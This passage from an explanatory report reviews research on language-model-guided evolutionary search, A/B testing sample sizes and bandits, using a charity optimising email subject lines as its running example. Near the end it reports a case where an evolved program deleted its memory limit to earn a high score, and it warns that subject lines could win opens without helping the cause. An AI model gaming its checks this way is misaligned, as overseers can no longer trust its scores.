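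The experiment therefore supports putting good past lines in the prompt, although it can't show whether readers would have preferred the results. When the search moved far from the original, it often settled on repetitive text, such as "You are the best that ever happened to me!" three times in a row. The classifier scored this text highly, and nothing in the score penalised repetition. The model also had no advantage on a ten-bit OneMax problem, where what it has learned from human writing is of little use. It found the answer in 16 of 20 runs, while a conventional operator found it in all 20.

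*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds explicit instructions for combining parents. It evolves prompts and scores each one by how well another model performs a task when given it. In one version, a prompt's chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to its score. The language model combines two parents and then alters the result. Once there are as many new prompts as old ones, the search pools them and keeps the higher-scoring half.

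A more elaborate version asks the model to find where two prompts differ and change only those parts, on the theory that good prompts share the parts that work. The model then combines these changes with the best prompt so far. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, changing only the parts that differed gave 75.6% accuracy, against 69.9% when the model could change everything. Across seven language-understanding tasks, this version averaged 77.1%, compared with 71.1% for instructions written by people.

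If the charity's two best lines were "£9 pays for a bed tonight" and "£9 pays for breakfast tonight", this method would keep "£9 pays for" and "tonight" and change the middle. But lines can also share words because they were adapted from the same earlier winner. If the charity never tested "tonight" against anything else, its presence in both lines is weak evidence that it helps.

### Learning from written feedback

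A language model can't tell from a 19% open rate alone what was wrong with a subject line. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves prompts with an operator that uses explanations as well as scores. It runs a prompt on a few training problems and records the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. A language model examines this record, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt. GEPA then tries the new prompt on the same problems, and tests it on a larger set only if it scores higher than the old one. In one case, a one-sentence prompt for searching documents grew into a page of advice, including a warning not to paraphrase the original question.

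Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's internal settings using only numerical rewards for successful attempts. GRPO had 24,000 trials on each task, each a single attempt at one problem. A trial is therefore closer to one supporter's reaction to a subject line than to a full evaluation of that subject line.

| Task | GEPA's trials | GEPA's score | GRPO's score after 24,000 trials |
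|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 6,871 | 62.3 | 43.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 3,593 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| Checking claims against documents | 7,051 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| Protecting private information | 2,426 | 91.9 | 86.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 1,839 | 32.0 | 38.0 |
| Other mathematics | 1,839 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks with 3 to 13 times fewer trials, and lost on competition mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues' headline figure of up to 35 times fewer counts only the trials GEPA ran until it found its best prompt, which was 678 trials on the instruction-following task. GEPA used most of its trials to measure which prompts were better, and needed only 79 to 737 for its diagnoses. Neither method varies its proposals blindly, so these ratios don't measure how much faster guided variation is than blind variation.

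The charity starts from a single winner, whereas GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one problem, unless another prompt makes it redundant. On four of the tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always edited the top scorer. The charity could similarly keep the subject line that gets the most opens from monthly donors, even if it loses among supporters as a whole.

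The written feedback is harder to reproduce, because a supporter who ignores an email usually gives no reason, whereas a program that crashes produces an error message. The charity could ask some supporters to compare two lines and explain their choice. *Feedback Descent* (2025) presents a method that could use these explanations. It keeps a single best text and gives the model the accumulated comments from pairwise comparisons, including those the new version lost. The method needs accurate comments, but supporters may not know why they open one email and delete another.

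### Where the guidance comes from

The model's predictions draw on human writing, the results of earlier rounds and whatever the prompt says about the audience. Meyerson and colleagues separated some of these influences by evolving prompts that would make an image generator's pictures as red, green or blue as possible. When they described the goal to the language model but gave no examples, progress soon stopped, and even randomly chosen human prompts eventually did better. When they gave examples without describing the goal, the model did about as well as a program that spliced two prompts together at a random point. When they gave both, it did substantially better than all of these alternatives.

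The quality of a model's proposals also depends on the text it was trained on. When Meyerson and colleagues searched for formulas to fit a set of data, a model trained on scientific papers gave better results than a general model of about the same size. For the charity, relevant training text would include fundraising appeals and advice on writing them, though that advice may be out of date or wrong.

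The charity can also tell the model what it thinks its audience responds to. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) gives a headline-writing prompt that names one of four strategies: summarise the article, arouse curiosity, appeal to emotion or address the reader directly. The prompt defines each strategy, and its definition of curiosity allows the model to withhold a key detail but not to mislead. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) does something similar for debating strategies by showing the model earlier examples from the same category, in a loop where models do the scoring.

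A model can write the theory as well. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) includes the hypothesis that words such as "secret" and "shocking" help headlines win because they make readers curious. If the charity added this hypothesis to its prompt, every new line would be based on the same idea. That is efficient if the idea is right, but if it's wrong, the charity might not find out, because it would have no lines without those words to compare.

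### Why the proposals are often alike

A language model favours common wording, which makes its lines coherent but also similar to one another. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and found that the models relied too heavily on a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhymes. The favourites varied between model families, and every model also used a wide range of less common choices.

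*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported repetition across more than 70 models, both within one model's answers and between different models. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly described it as a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 more recent models, and 80.5% of 750 answers used a river. Only 13.6% used a weaver, and there were many rarer comparisons. Much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

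Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration, but they argue that the broader case is unproven. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and nobody had collected human answers, which might also be about rivers. They also criticise *Artificial Hivemind* for treating an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, because 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8. A charity that used 0.8 as its cut-off for duplicates could discard many lines that make different appeals.

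One suspected cause is alignment training, which adjusts a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites research in which aligned models did worse than unaligned ones on tasks that call for unpredictable output, and a study in which models trained on people's preferences could do better when quality also counted. In the charity's formula, such training may reduce the spread, *s*, and raise the average, *m*.

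The wording of the request also matters. In Gurkan and colleagues' chains of program edits, the prompt "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures in 300 changes, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140, about as many as random replacement. The choice of model also mattered, and one model with reasoning switched on reached 225.

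Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that changes to the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The charity could ask for each of its nine lines to use a different kind of appeal, or divide the work between several models. It would still have to test its instructions, because Gurkan and colleagues found that requests with similar meanings could produce very different amounts of variety. They recommend running chains without selection to find wording that keeps producing new variants, which the charity could do without sending any emails.

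## Measured speed-ups from model-guided search

To measure how much the language model speeds up the search, the charity would have to start both schemes from the same initial line and test the same number of lines in each, on groups of the same size, so that only the operator differed. Researchers have run roughly similar comparisons on computer programs, molecules, materials and error-correcting codes, where a computer scores each candidate. However, many published speed-ups are relative to another model-guided system, so the advantage over blind search remains unknown.

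### Records and efficiency claims

FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, made this kind of search well known. Like ShinkaEvolve, they evolve computer programs. FunSearch found new constructions in pure mathematics, and AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical bounds. These results show that model-guided search can find things people had missed, but they don't show how many evaluations another method would have needed.

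Xing, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* that most systems report only the best of many runs. FunSearch succeeded in 4 of 140 runs, so repeating the work would take about 35 runs per success on average. The size of a single run also varies, from about 150 model calls for ShinkaEvolve to 204,800 candidates for ThetaEvolve.

ShinkaEvolve is often cited for its efficiency because it used only 150 samples on the task of packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reran the system with its standard prompt, and all three runs reached the published result. That prompt includes the best known total and advice to place circles at the corners and edges. With almost no such advice in the prompt, only one of three runs succeeded. Six runs are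 too few for a precise estimate, but part of the efficiency evidently came from the advice a person had written into the prompt.

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) reports the largest speed-up. On a problem of scheduling database transactions, the LEVI system passed every rival system's final score within about 50 evaluations, which Tanveer counts as up to 15 times greater sample efficiency. All the systems used the same model and budget. LEVI starts from several deliberately different solutions instead of one, and its archive keeps the best solution of each kind. A small model makes about 90% of the edits. At intervals, a larger model is given the best solutions of several kinds and has to propose one of a different kind.

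LEVI also evolved prompts for answering questions that need several documents. It outperformed GEPA, the system that learns from written feedback, using about 2,750 trials to GEPA's 6,870. Every system it was compared with also used a language model, so these figures help in choosing between model-guided systems, but the factor of 15 does not measure how much guided variation gains over blind variation.

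### Comparisons with blind search

Direct comparisons with blind search give mixed results. A language model beat random mutation at repairing bugs in Lehman and colleagues' study, but one did worse than a conventional operator on a ten-bit puzzle in Meyerson and colleagues' study. Both tasks were small and artificial, and results from more realistic tasks are harder to interpret.

Chemists can compare methods that evolve molecules with and without a language model. GraphGA is a standard genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate molecules and keeps the best. MolLEO also evolves molecules, but uses a language model to edit them. *MolWorld* (2026) uses both as baselines and describes MolLEO as helpful when evaluations are limited, but that description doesn't include a speed-up factor.

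Measured speed-ups depend partly on what is counted. *MolWorld* gives each method a fixed number of new evaluations but lets it use models and other resources prepared beforehand, so whatever a language model learned in training isn't counted. In MolLEO's tasks of finding molecules that inhibit two particular proteins, *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) rejects chemically invalid proposals without counting them as evaluations, which helps any operator that produces many of them. Similarly, if the charity threw out ungrammatical lines before sending any, its random program would look better per evaluation, although somebody would have to do the filtering.

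The most informative comparison comes from *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, by Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues at IBM (2026). They used language models to evolve programs that generate whole families of codes for protecting quantum computers from errors. Such a code spreads *k* qubits of information over *n* physical qubits. Its distance, *d*, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without detection. A good code has a high *k* and a high *d*.

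For comparison, a genetic algorithm made blind edits to the same kind of program. It changed numbers and loop limits, and copied, removed or reordered blocks. The comparison used the sum of the highest *k* found at each of eight code layouts, which a computer can calculate exactly.

| Search | Evaluations | Sum of highest *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Starting program, without evolution | 21,962 | 276 |
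| Genetic algorithm on the same kind of program | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Best model-evolved program, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Best model-evolved program, second campaign | 15,690 | 464 |
| Best model-evolved program, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm beat the model by 47% with about a fifteenth of the evaluations. In the second campaign, where the budgets were closest, the blind edits scored more than twice as high. The genetic algorithm came close to the highest possible sum of 1,080.

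However, all of the genetic algorithm's codes had a distance of 2 or less, so they were useless for correcting errors. Neither this algorithm nor a second one that edited codes directly scored above 4 on *kd*²/*n*, a common figure of merit that takes distance into account. The model's codes reached 8, or 12 counting a code that turned out to be two copies of a known code side by side.

Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from either result. The budgets were unequal, and the genetic algorithm received no feedback about distance, so nothing steered it toward codes with a high distance. The model received such feedback, but much of it was wrong because the program that estimated distances gave figures up to 12 times too high, especially for codes with a high *k*.

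The history of one winning program makes the model's advantage look less like foresight. The program's largest improvement, 40%, came when the model identified that the code with the highest *k* kept two variables separate, and based a new strategy on that pattern. Shuffling existing blocks could not have produced this strategy. But every code of that type in IBM's catalogue has a distance of 2 or 4, so the model had made an intelligent change that improved a misleading score. The charity's model would do the same if it worked out which subject lines get supporters to open emails but not to give.

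In the search for new materials, guided and "unguided" variation gave almost the same results. In *LLEMA*, Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose crystals that must meet several requirements at once, such as minimum hardness and stiffness. They compared four versions on four tasks, with 250 iterations each and somewhat relaxed requirements. The hit rate is the share of proposals that meet every requirement, and "already known" means the proposal repeats a material from an existing database.

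| Version | Hit rate | Stable | Already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 4.4% | 1.8% | 95.3% |
| With a memory of past successes and failures | 15.1% | 20.1% | 58.3% |
| With mutation and crossover | 29.8% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| Full system, with rules from chemistry | 30.2% | 27.6% | 16.6% |

The mutation-and-crossover version seems to use the language model without the chemical rules, such as replacing an element with another from the same group of the periodic table. Abhyankar and colleagues call this version unguided, but their table lists it as an addition to the language model, and they took its design from FunSearch, in which a language model writes the mutations. If it does use the model, the near tie of 29.8% and 30.2% is little evidence about blind search, but it suggests that the rules did more to make the materials stable and new than to make them meet the requirements.

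In the top row, the model was asked for new materials without any feedback, and it almost always repeated existing ones. If the charity asks a model for new subject lines, the model may likewise begin with lines that supporters have already seen from other charities.

### Sampling without selection

Suppose the charity asked its model for 50 lines at once, tested them all and kept the best, with no second round and no feedback to the model on the results. If this worked as well as several weeks of evolution, the gain would come from the model's knowledge rather than from the loop.

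Gideoni and colleagues tested this idea and a slightly more elaborate one. The simpler method draws independent programs from a language model and picks the best at the end. The other works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

With a budget of $20 per method per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Both were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. All the methods used the same prompts and models from the same family. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because it was expensive, so luck may have affected individual results. Both simple methods also won on eight of ten programming problems that call for clever shortcuts, with 50 programs per method.

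Feedback from earlier attempts still helped on some tasks. In six of ten machine-learning competitions, sampling in rounds matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such contests. Independent sampling did so in only two.

The definition of the problem often mattered more than the search. One of the nine problems is to make a bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to let a search consider a wider class of functions, and every method they tried reached 0.3482.

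In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for deciding what a language model can drop from its working memory. Early versions stalled at a score of about 84 out of 100. The researchers then changed the information the rules could use and started again from a better rule, which scored about 91.2 before evolution added another 0.2 points.

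The charity could make the same mistake about what caused the improvement if it compares its final subject line with last year's. Someone may have rewritten the appeal before the search began, or decided to test the sender's name as well as the subject line. Those decisions could account for most of the improvement, whether or not the charity used a language model.

The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

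| Task | Blind baseline | Guided method | Budget | Result | Was it fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum codes, sum of highest *k* | Genetic algorithm | Model-evolved programs | 14,000 against 213,000 evaluations | Blind search 47% higher | No: unequal budgets and feedback |
| Quantum codes, figure of merit | Genetic algorithms | Model-evolved programs | Unequal | At most 4 for blind search, 8 to 12 for the model | No: unequal budgets and feedback |
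| Materials, hit rate | Mutation and crossover, probably by a model | LLEMA | 250 iterations each | 29.8% against 30.2% | Equal budgets, but a doubtful baseline |
| Nine mathematical problems | None (sampling in rounds from a model) | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | Sampling at least as good on six | Mostly: same prompts, but single runs |
| Transaction scheduling | None (other guided systems) | LEVI | Same model and budget | Up to 15 times fewer evaluations | Yes, between guided systems |

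No row has a clearly blind baseline with equal budgets and feedback, so none reliably shows by what factor guided variation outperforms blind variation.

### What good operators have in common

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* compared 15 models by using each one to write new candidates in the same evolutionary loop. The eight tasks included finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, fitting equations to data, packing items into bins, and writing prompts for summarising dialogues or simplifying sentences. On each task, every model started with the same candidates and wrote ten new ones in each of 30 rounds. Each model did every task twice, for a total of 72,000 candidates across all models.

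The study measured each model's one-shot ability as the best of 12 attempts at a task without evolution. This ability predicted the final result when the model served as the evolution operator, but models with nearly the same one-shot ability often had very different final results. DeepSeek-V3 had the best first round but did not make the largest gains afterwards.

The number of rounds that set a new record explained about twice as much of the variation in outcomes as one-shot ability did. This is partly to be expected, because a run's best score can rise only by setting records. But successful runs mostly made frequent small improvements, especially in the early rounds, when they could have succeeded through a few big jumps.

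A second measure, the local refinement rate, describes the operator more directly. It is the share of a model's valid proposals that score higher than the parents it was shown. In a statistical model that included one-shot ability and the average size of a change, larger changes were associated with worse results. Once the refinement rate was added, the size of the change no longer predicted results, and the share of variation explained rose from 20% to 37%. Large edits seem to do harm because they are less likely to improve on their parents.

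For the charity, the refinement rate would be the share of new lines that truly beat last week's winner. In the earlier illustrative calculation, it is 31% for the blind operator and 50% for both the guided operator and the guided but narrow one, even though the narrow one gained only half as much per round under exact measurement. A charity that chose its model by refinement rate alone could therefore pick one that reliably makes trivial improvements.

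Novelty, measured as the distance from the nearest earlier candidate, did not predict the final result. It made a new record more likely in rounds where the candidates were close together, but not when they were widely scattered. The charity might do better with an unusual variation on a successful appeal than with nine unrelated experiments.

To test whether refinement causes success, the researchers replaced some of a good refiner's proposals with those of a poor refiner that had similar one-shot ability. Results on the 60-city routes and on bin packing got steadily worse as the poor refiner's share grew. The effect was weaker and less consistent on prompts for summarising, the closest of the three tasks to writing persuasive text. The researchers also acknowledge that changing the model changes more than its refinement rate. The models were mostly from 2023 to 2025, such as GPT-4o and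 Gemini 1.5, so their ranking is out of date even if the pattern holds.

### Dividing a fixed number of calls

The charity must also decide how to divide its tests. With 512 tests, it could try 512 lines at once, revise a single line 512 times in a row, or do something in between. Xing and colleagues studied this choice with five small open models and three geometry problems, including the circle packing. In each round, the model wrote several revisions of the best program so far. The researchers repeated each setting ten times and scaled the scores so that 1 matched the best published solution.

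Working in rounds helped modestly. With 128 calls, the best division into rounds beat a single large batch by up to 0.119, but by only 0.016 when a model had almost reached the top score. Gideoni and colleagues' larger model came within 0.2% of the best circle packing without using rounds, so a stronger model may leave less for later rounds to improve.

The best division depended on the problem. Xing and colleagues fitted a formula for the remaining gap between the score *V* and 1, given *T* rounds of *N* candidates:

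log(1 − *V*) = *β*₀ + *a* log *T* + *b* log *N* + *c* log *T* log *N*

When *c* is clearly negative, rounds and candidates make each other more valuable, and a balance between them works best. This happened with a problem about spacing 16 points evenly. For 512 calls, the fitted formula gives a best division of about 15 rounds of 33 candidates for a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 56 rounds of 9 for one with 14 billion. When *c* is close to zero, the best division is near one of the extremes. For circle packing, many rounds with few candidates did best, though a wide range of divisions did nearly as well.

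Xing and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a large batch depends on how often the model produces candidates with the right general approach. If such candidates are rare, a large batch is more likely to include at least one, which later rounds can refine. If they are common, the search can start refining straight away.

These calculations ignore the week that each round takes the charity. At that rate, 56 rounds take more than a year, 15 take under four months, and a single batch takes one week.

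Even with the same settings, some runs got stuck at a low score. Xing and colleagues therefore ran ten searches in parallel and used a multi-armed bandit, a rule that gives more tries to options that have done well but still sometimes tries the others. With the same model, prompt and number of calls, this raised the average score by 12.3% over the best standard system. On the problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, one model's average rose from 0.68 with a single line of descent to 0.87.

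The charity could copy this by developing several appeals separately, perhaps one about beds, one about volunteers and one about the cold, and giving more of each week's tests to the most promising one. It should then depend less on a lucky start, if its measurements are good enough to identify the promising appeal.

### From exact scores to human reactions

Most of these searches used scores that were easy to compute and close to exact. A computer checking a circle packing gets the same answer every time. The charity, by contrast, needs 1,000 supporters for each evaluation and can test ten lines a week. LEVI's 50 evaluations would take it five weeks, and ShinkaEvolve's 150 would take 15 weeks. The genetic algorithm's 14,000 would take 27 years and 14 million emails. Blind search did well on the quantum codes when it had many evaluations, but the charity can run only a few dozen.

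Noise is a greater obstacle, as an experiment by Gideoni and colleagues shows. In it, several systems designed scaffolds, which are procedures that call a language model several times to answer a competition mathematics question. The answers vary between attempts, so a scaffold's measured accuracy does too. Each search tested dozens of scaffolds and chose the one with the highest measured accuracy.

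On new questions, the winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the model was simply asked several times and the most common answer taken, accuracy fell by only about 5 points, and this method beat all the winners. When the researchers measured the scaffolds again with more repetitions, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling, so the searches had mostly selected scaffolds that scored well by luck.

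Retesting the best fifth of the candidates solved much of the problem. Retesting and a stricter selection rule together let independent sampling find a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners. The charity could likewise resend its two best lines before building on either.

Noise also weakens the feedback that a model learns from. With groups of 1,000 and an open rate of 20%, chance typically shifts a measured rate by about 1.3 percentage points. This would often hide the small improvements that good operators make, and the model would sometimes be given a line that scored well by chance as an example of what works. *LLEMA* reports a test in which small random errors were added to every score. Fewer proposals met the requirements, but the search still favoured mostly the same chemical elements. The charity's errors would be larger relative to the differences it is trying to detect.

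Even exact scoring can reward a program for breaking the intended rules. In one of Poudel and colleagues' runs, a mutation deleted the few characters that limited how much the program could keep in memory. The program then kept everything and received an excellent score until the researchers tightened the rules. They could fix the test because they knew exactly what a valid answer looked like. It is much harder to list every way a subject line can earn opens without helping the shelter.

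The charity could still measure its own speed-up by randomly dividing its supporters among three schemes. The first would test random edits, the second would test lines from a model that never sees any results, and the third would test lines from a model that sees every result so far. All three would start from the same subject line, test the same number of lines, and retest their winners on fresh supporters. The second scheme's lead over the first would show how much the model's training helps, and the third's lead over the second would show how much seeing the results helps.

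## How many human reactions it takes to pick a winner

A language model can write new subject lines almost for free, but supporters still have to react to every line the charity tests. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a test needs:

people per version = 16 × variance / difference²

The difference is the smallest true gap between two versions that the test should detect. The variance measures how much individual reactions differ. For a yes-or-no reaction such as a click, it equals *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who click.

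The 16 comes from two conventional standards. At the 5% significance level, a test of two equally good versions wrongly shows a difference 5% of the time. With 80% power, a test detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. To meet both standards, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. With *n* people per version, the squared standard error is 2 × variance / *n*. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² × variance / difference², and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

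Suppose 2.0% of people click on one advertisement and 2.2% click on another. The variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and the difference is 0.002, so the test needs 16 × 0.0196 / 0.002² = 78,400 people per version. Researchers who study opinions often measure a message's effect in standard deviations of people's answers, which makes the variance 1. If two messages' effects differ by 0.05 standard deviations, the test needs 16 / 0.05² = 6,400 people per version. The click test needs more people because the difference between 2.0% and 2.2% is only 0.014 standard deviations.

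With groups of 1,000 and an open rate of 20%, the charity can reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points. To detect a difference of 1 point, it would need 25,600 supporters for each line, or 256,000 for ten lines.

### Choosing takes fewer people than proving

The charity has to send something next week, so it can choose the line with the highest measured rate without proving that it is better. With 78,400 people per version, the better of the two advertisements would have the higher measured rate about 99.8% of the time. With about 7,000 per version, this would happen 80% of the time, and a wrong choice would lower the rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

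The formula for the gain per round gives the ten guided lines in the earlier illustrative table an expected gain of 1.54 points with exact measurement, 1.30 with groups of 4,000 and 0.95 with groups of 1,000. Moving from groups of 1,000 to groups of 4,000 takes four times as many emails but raises the expected gain by only a little over a third. The charity could instead use those emails for four rounds with groups of 1,000 and gain up to 3.8 points, provided the model kept writing lines as good and as varied relative to each new winner. So when proposals are good on average, several small, noisy tests can be better than one large test.

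### Why the winner looks better than it is

Small tests make progress look larger than it is. If the charity sent each of ten equally good lines to 1,000 people, luck alone would put the highest measured open rate about 1.9 points above the true rate. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner would appear to lead the average new line by 2.5 points, but its true lead would be about 1 point. This happens because a lucky line is more likely to finish first, as happened with the scaffolds in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment.

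A charity that added up the apparent leads of 20 weekly winners would overstate its progress by a factor of 2.6. It could avoid this by resending each winner to new supporters. If it had a good estimate of the true spread, it could instead multiply each apparent lead by *r*², which is 0.38 in this example.

### Dropping weak versions early

Equal groups waste emails on lines that are clearly worse. Suppose one line has a true open rate of 20%, another has 19% and the other eight have 15%. Finding the 1-point gap takes 25,600 supporters per line, so ten equal groups would use 256,000 emails. But about 1,000 supporters per line are enough to find a 5-point gap. If the charity drops the eight weak lines at that stage and continues with the other two, it uses about 59,000 emails, or 77% fewer. The real saving would be smaller, because the charity doesn't know the true rates, and each extra look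 at the results is another chance to drop the best line by mistake.

Bandit algorithms, which give more tries to options that have done well, adjust the shares continuously. One standard rule, the upper confidence bound, gives each version a score after *t* views in total:

score = measured click rate + α × √(ln *t* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of people who have seen that version, and α sets how much the rule favours exploration. The next person sees the version with the highest score. A version can therefore get more views either because it has done well or because so few people have seen it that its true rate is still uncertain.

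Bandits suit a website better than a weekly email, which the charity would have to send over several hours to learn from the first replies. They also show weak lines to very few people, which increases this week's opens but leaves the language model with unreliable scores for the failed lines, which it could have learned from. An algorithm designed to identify the best version may suit an evolutionary search better than one designed to collect the most clicks along the way.

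### Combining predictions with tests

A bandit normally starts by treating all versions as equally promising. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) starts it with a language model's predictions instead. The paper's data came from Upworthy, a US publisher that tested several headlines for each article. The Upworthy archive covers 17,681 tests from 2013 to 2015, with 77,245 headlines and 277 million views.

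They first had models pick the most-clicked headline in each test without showing any headline to readers.

| Method | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 30% to 34% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 38% to 40% |
| Linear model using OpenAI's embeddings | 46% |
| Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on past tests | 47% |
| GPT-4o, trained on past tests | 49% |

Examples of past winners helped GPT-4 only slightly, and it did almost as well when the examples named the wrong winners. Training on thousands of past tests helped more. People struggled too, doing no better than chance in 4,571 responses about pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates.

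These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current one might do much better. The scores also understate how well the models predict, because luck partly decided the recorded winners. Each headline had about 3,600 views and an average click rate of about 1.35%. By the rule of thumb, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 percentage points, which is more than half the average rate. In an earlier version of the study, Ye and colleagues found that only 28% of 140,655 headline pairs differed significantly. On those pairs, the trained models picked the better headline 82% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

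LOLA combines the trained Llama model with a bandit. For each headline, it calculates the ordinary upper confidence bound and a second one that treats the model's prediction as if it came from 1,000 earlier views. The headline's score is the smaller of the two, which limits the effect of the model overrating a poor headline. The following example uses the study's setting of α = 0.08 and invented results after 1,000 total views, some of which were for other headlines.

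| | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Views so far | 400 | 100 |
| Clicks so far | 6 (1.5%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| Ordinary bound | 2.55% | 3.10% |
| Model's prediction | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Bound that includes the prediction | 2.13% | 1.82% |

An ordinary bandit would show B to the next reader because so few people have seen it. LOLA would show A because the prediction makes it unlikely that B is better than A.

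Ye and colleagues compared the methods by simulating clicks from each headline's recorded click rate. The A/B test used the first 20% of views to choose a headline, then showed that headline for the rest.

| Views per headline | LOLA's extra clicks over the model alone | Over the bandit alone | Over the A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
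| 1,000 | 5.0% | 2.2% | 5.1% |

With very few views, LOLA did no better than the model alone because it had too little time to learn from readers. With more views, testing corrected the model's mistakes, and the head start from its predictions mattered less. The simulations probably somewhat overstate how much the choice of headline mattered, because luck made the recorded rates differ more than the true rates did.

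The figure of 1,000 views is a rough measure of how much the model's knowledge is worth, because Ye and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that earned the most clicks on a separate set of tests. An extra 1,000 views per headline would help an organisation with a small audience, but that is little more than 1% of the 78,400 views needed to tell a 2.0% click rate from 2.2%.

### How much messages differ

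Since selection depends on differences between variants, even a perfect test can gain only as much as real messages differ.

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) measured these differences for political advertising, using 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns had run through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 people. Each person watched an ad or an unrelated public service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The archive includes every eligible experiment, so campaigns couldn't leave out ads that failed.

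The measured effects of ads differ partly by chance. Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much variation chance should produce and attributed the rest to true differences. The table gives effects in points on a 100-point scale. Its last column applies the rule of thumb to two ads whose effects differ by one standard deviation of the true effects within an experiment. It assumes that people's answers have a standard deviation of 50 points.

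| Elections | Average effect | True standard deviation | Within one experiment | People per ad in the archive | People per ad by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 479 | 25,000 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 348 | 290,000 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 717 | 370,000 |

The last column is too high for 2020. Swayable asked people about their politics before they watched anything, and analysts can use those answers to remove much of the variation. If the answers explained 80% of the variation (an illustrative figure), a presidential test would still need more than 70,000 people per ad.

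The true standard deviation of the ads' effects is about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation above average would work about three times as well as an ad one standard deviation below. This fits Hewitt's conclusion in *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022) that one message may be many times more effective than another with the same goal, even though campaign messages have very small effects on average.

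Even a test far smaller than the rule recommends can make use of such differences. If a campaign in 2018 had tested ten ads on 479 people each and chosen the apparent best, the figures above imply that this ad would have seemed to beat the average by about 4 points. Its true lead would have been about 0.9 points, which is still 40% of the average effect.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many votes a Senate campaign would gain by testing its ads. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to make, that each test participant costs $2.50, and that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,200 more with it. The best plan in these simulations spent 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. A language model could reduce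 the cost of producing each ad, but the campaign would still pay $2.50 for every test participant.

General theories of persuasion were a poor substitute for testing. Research assistants recorded features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts, and Hewitt and colleagues checked whether any predicted an ad's effect. Almost none did so consistently, and a feature that helped in one election often failed to help in another. A language model would get little guidance from the same theories, though it might pick up patterns they miss.

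Other kinds of message also differ only modestly in their effects. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study of 4,964 website experiments in which the effects had a standard deviation of 0.043, close to the 0.05 in the earlier calculation. They also cite a test of 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination, in which the effects ranged from 1 to 3 percentage points.

### Asking people to choose

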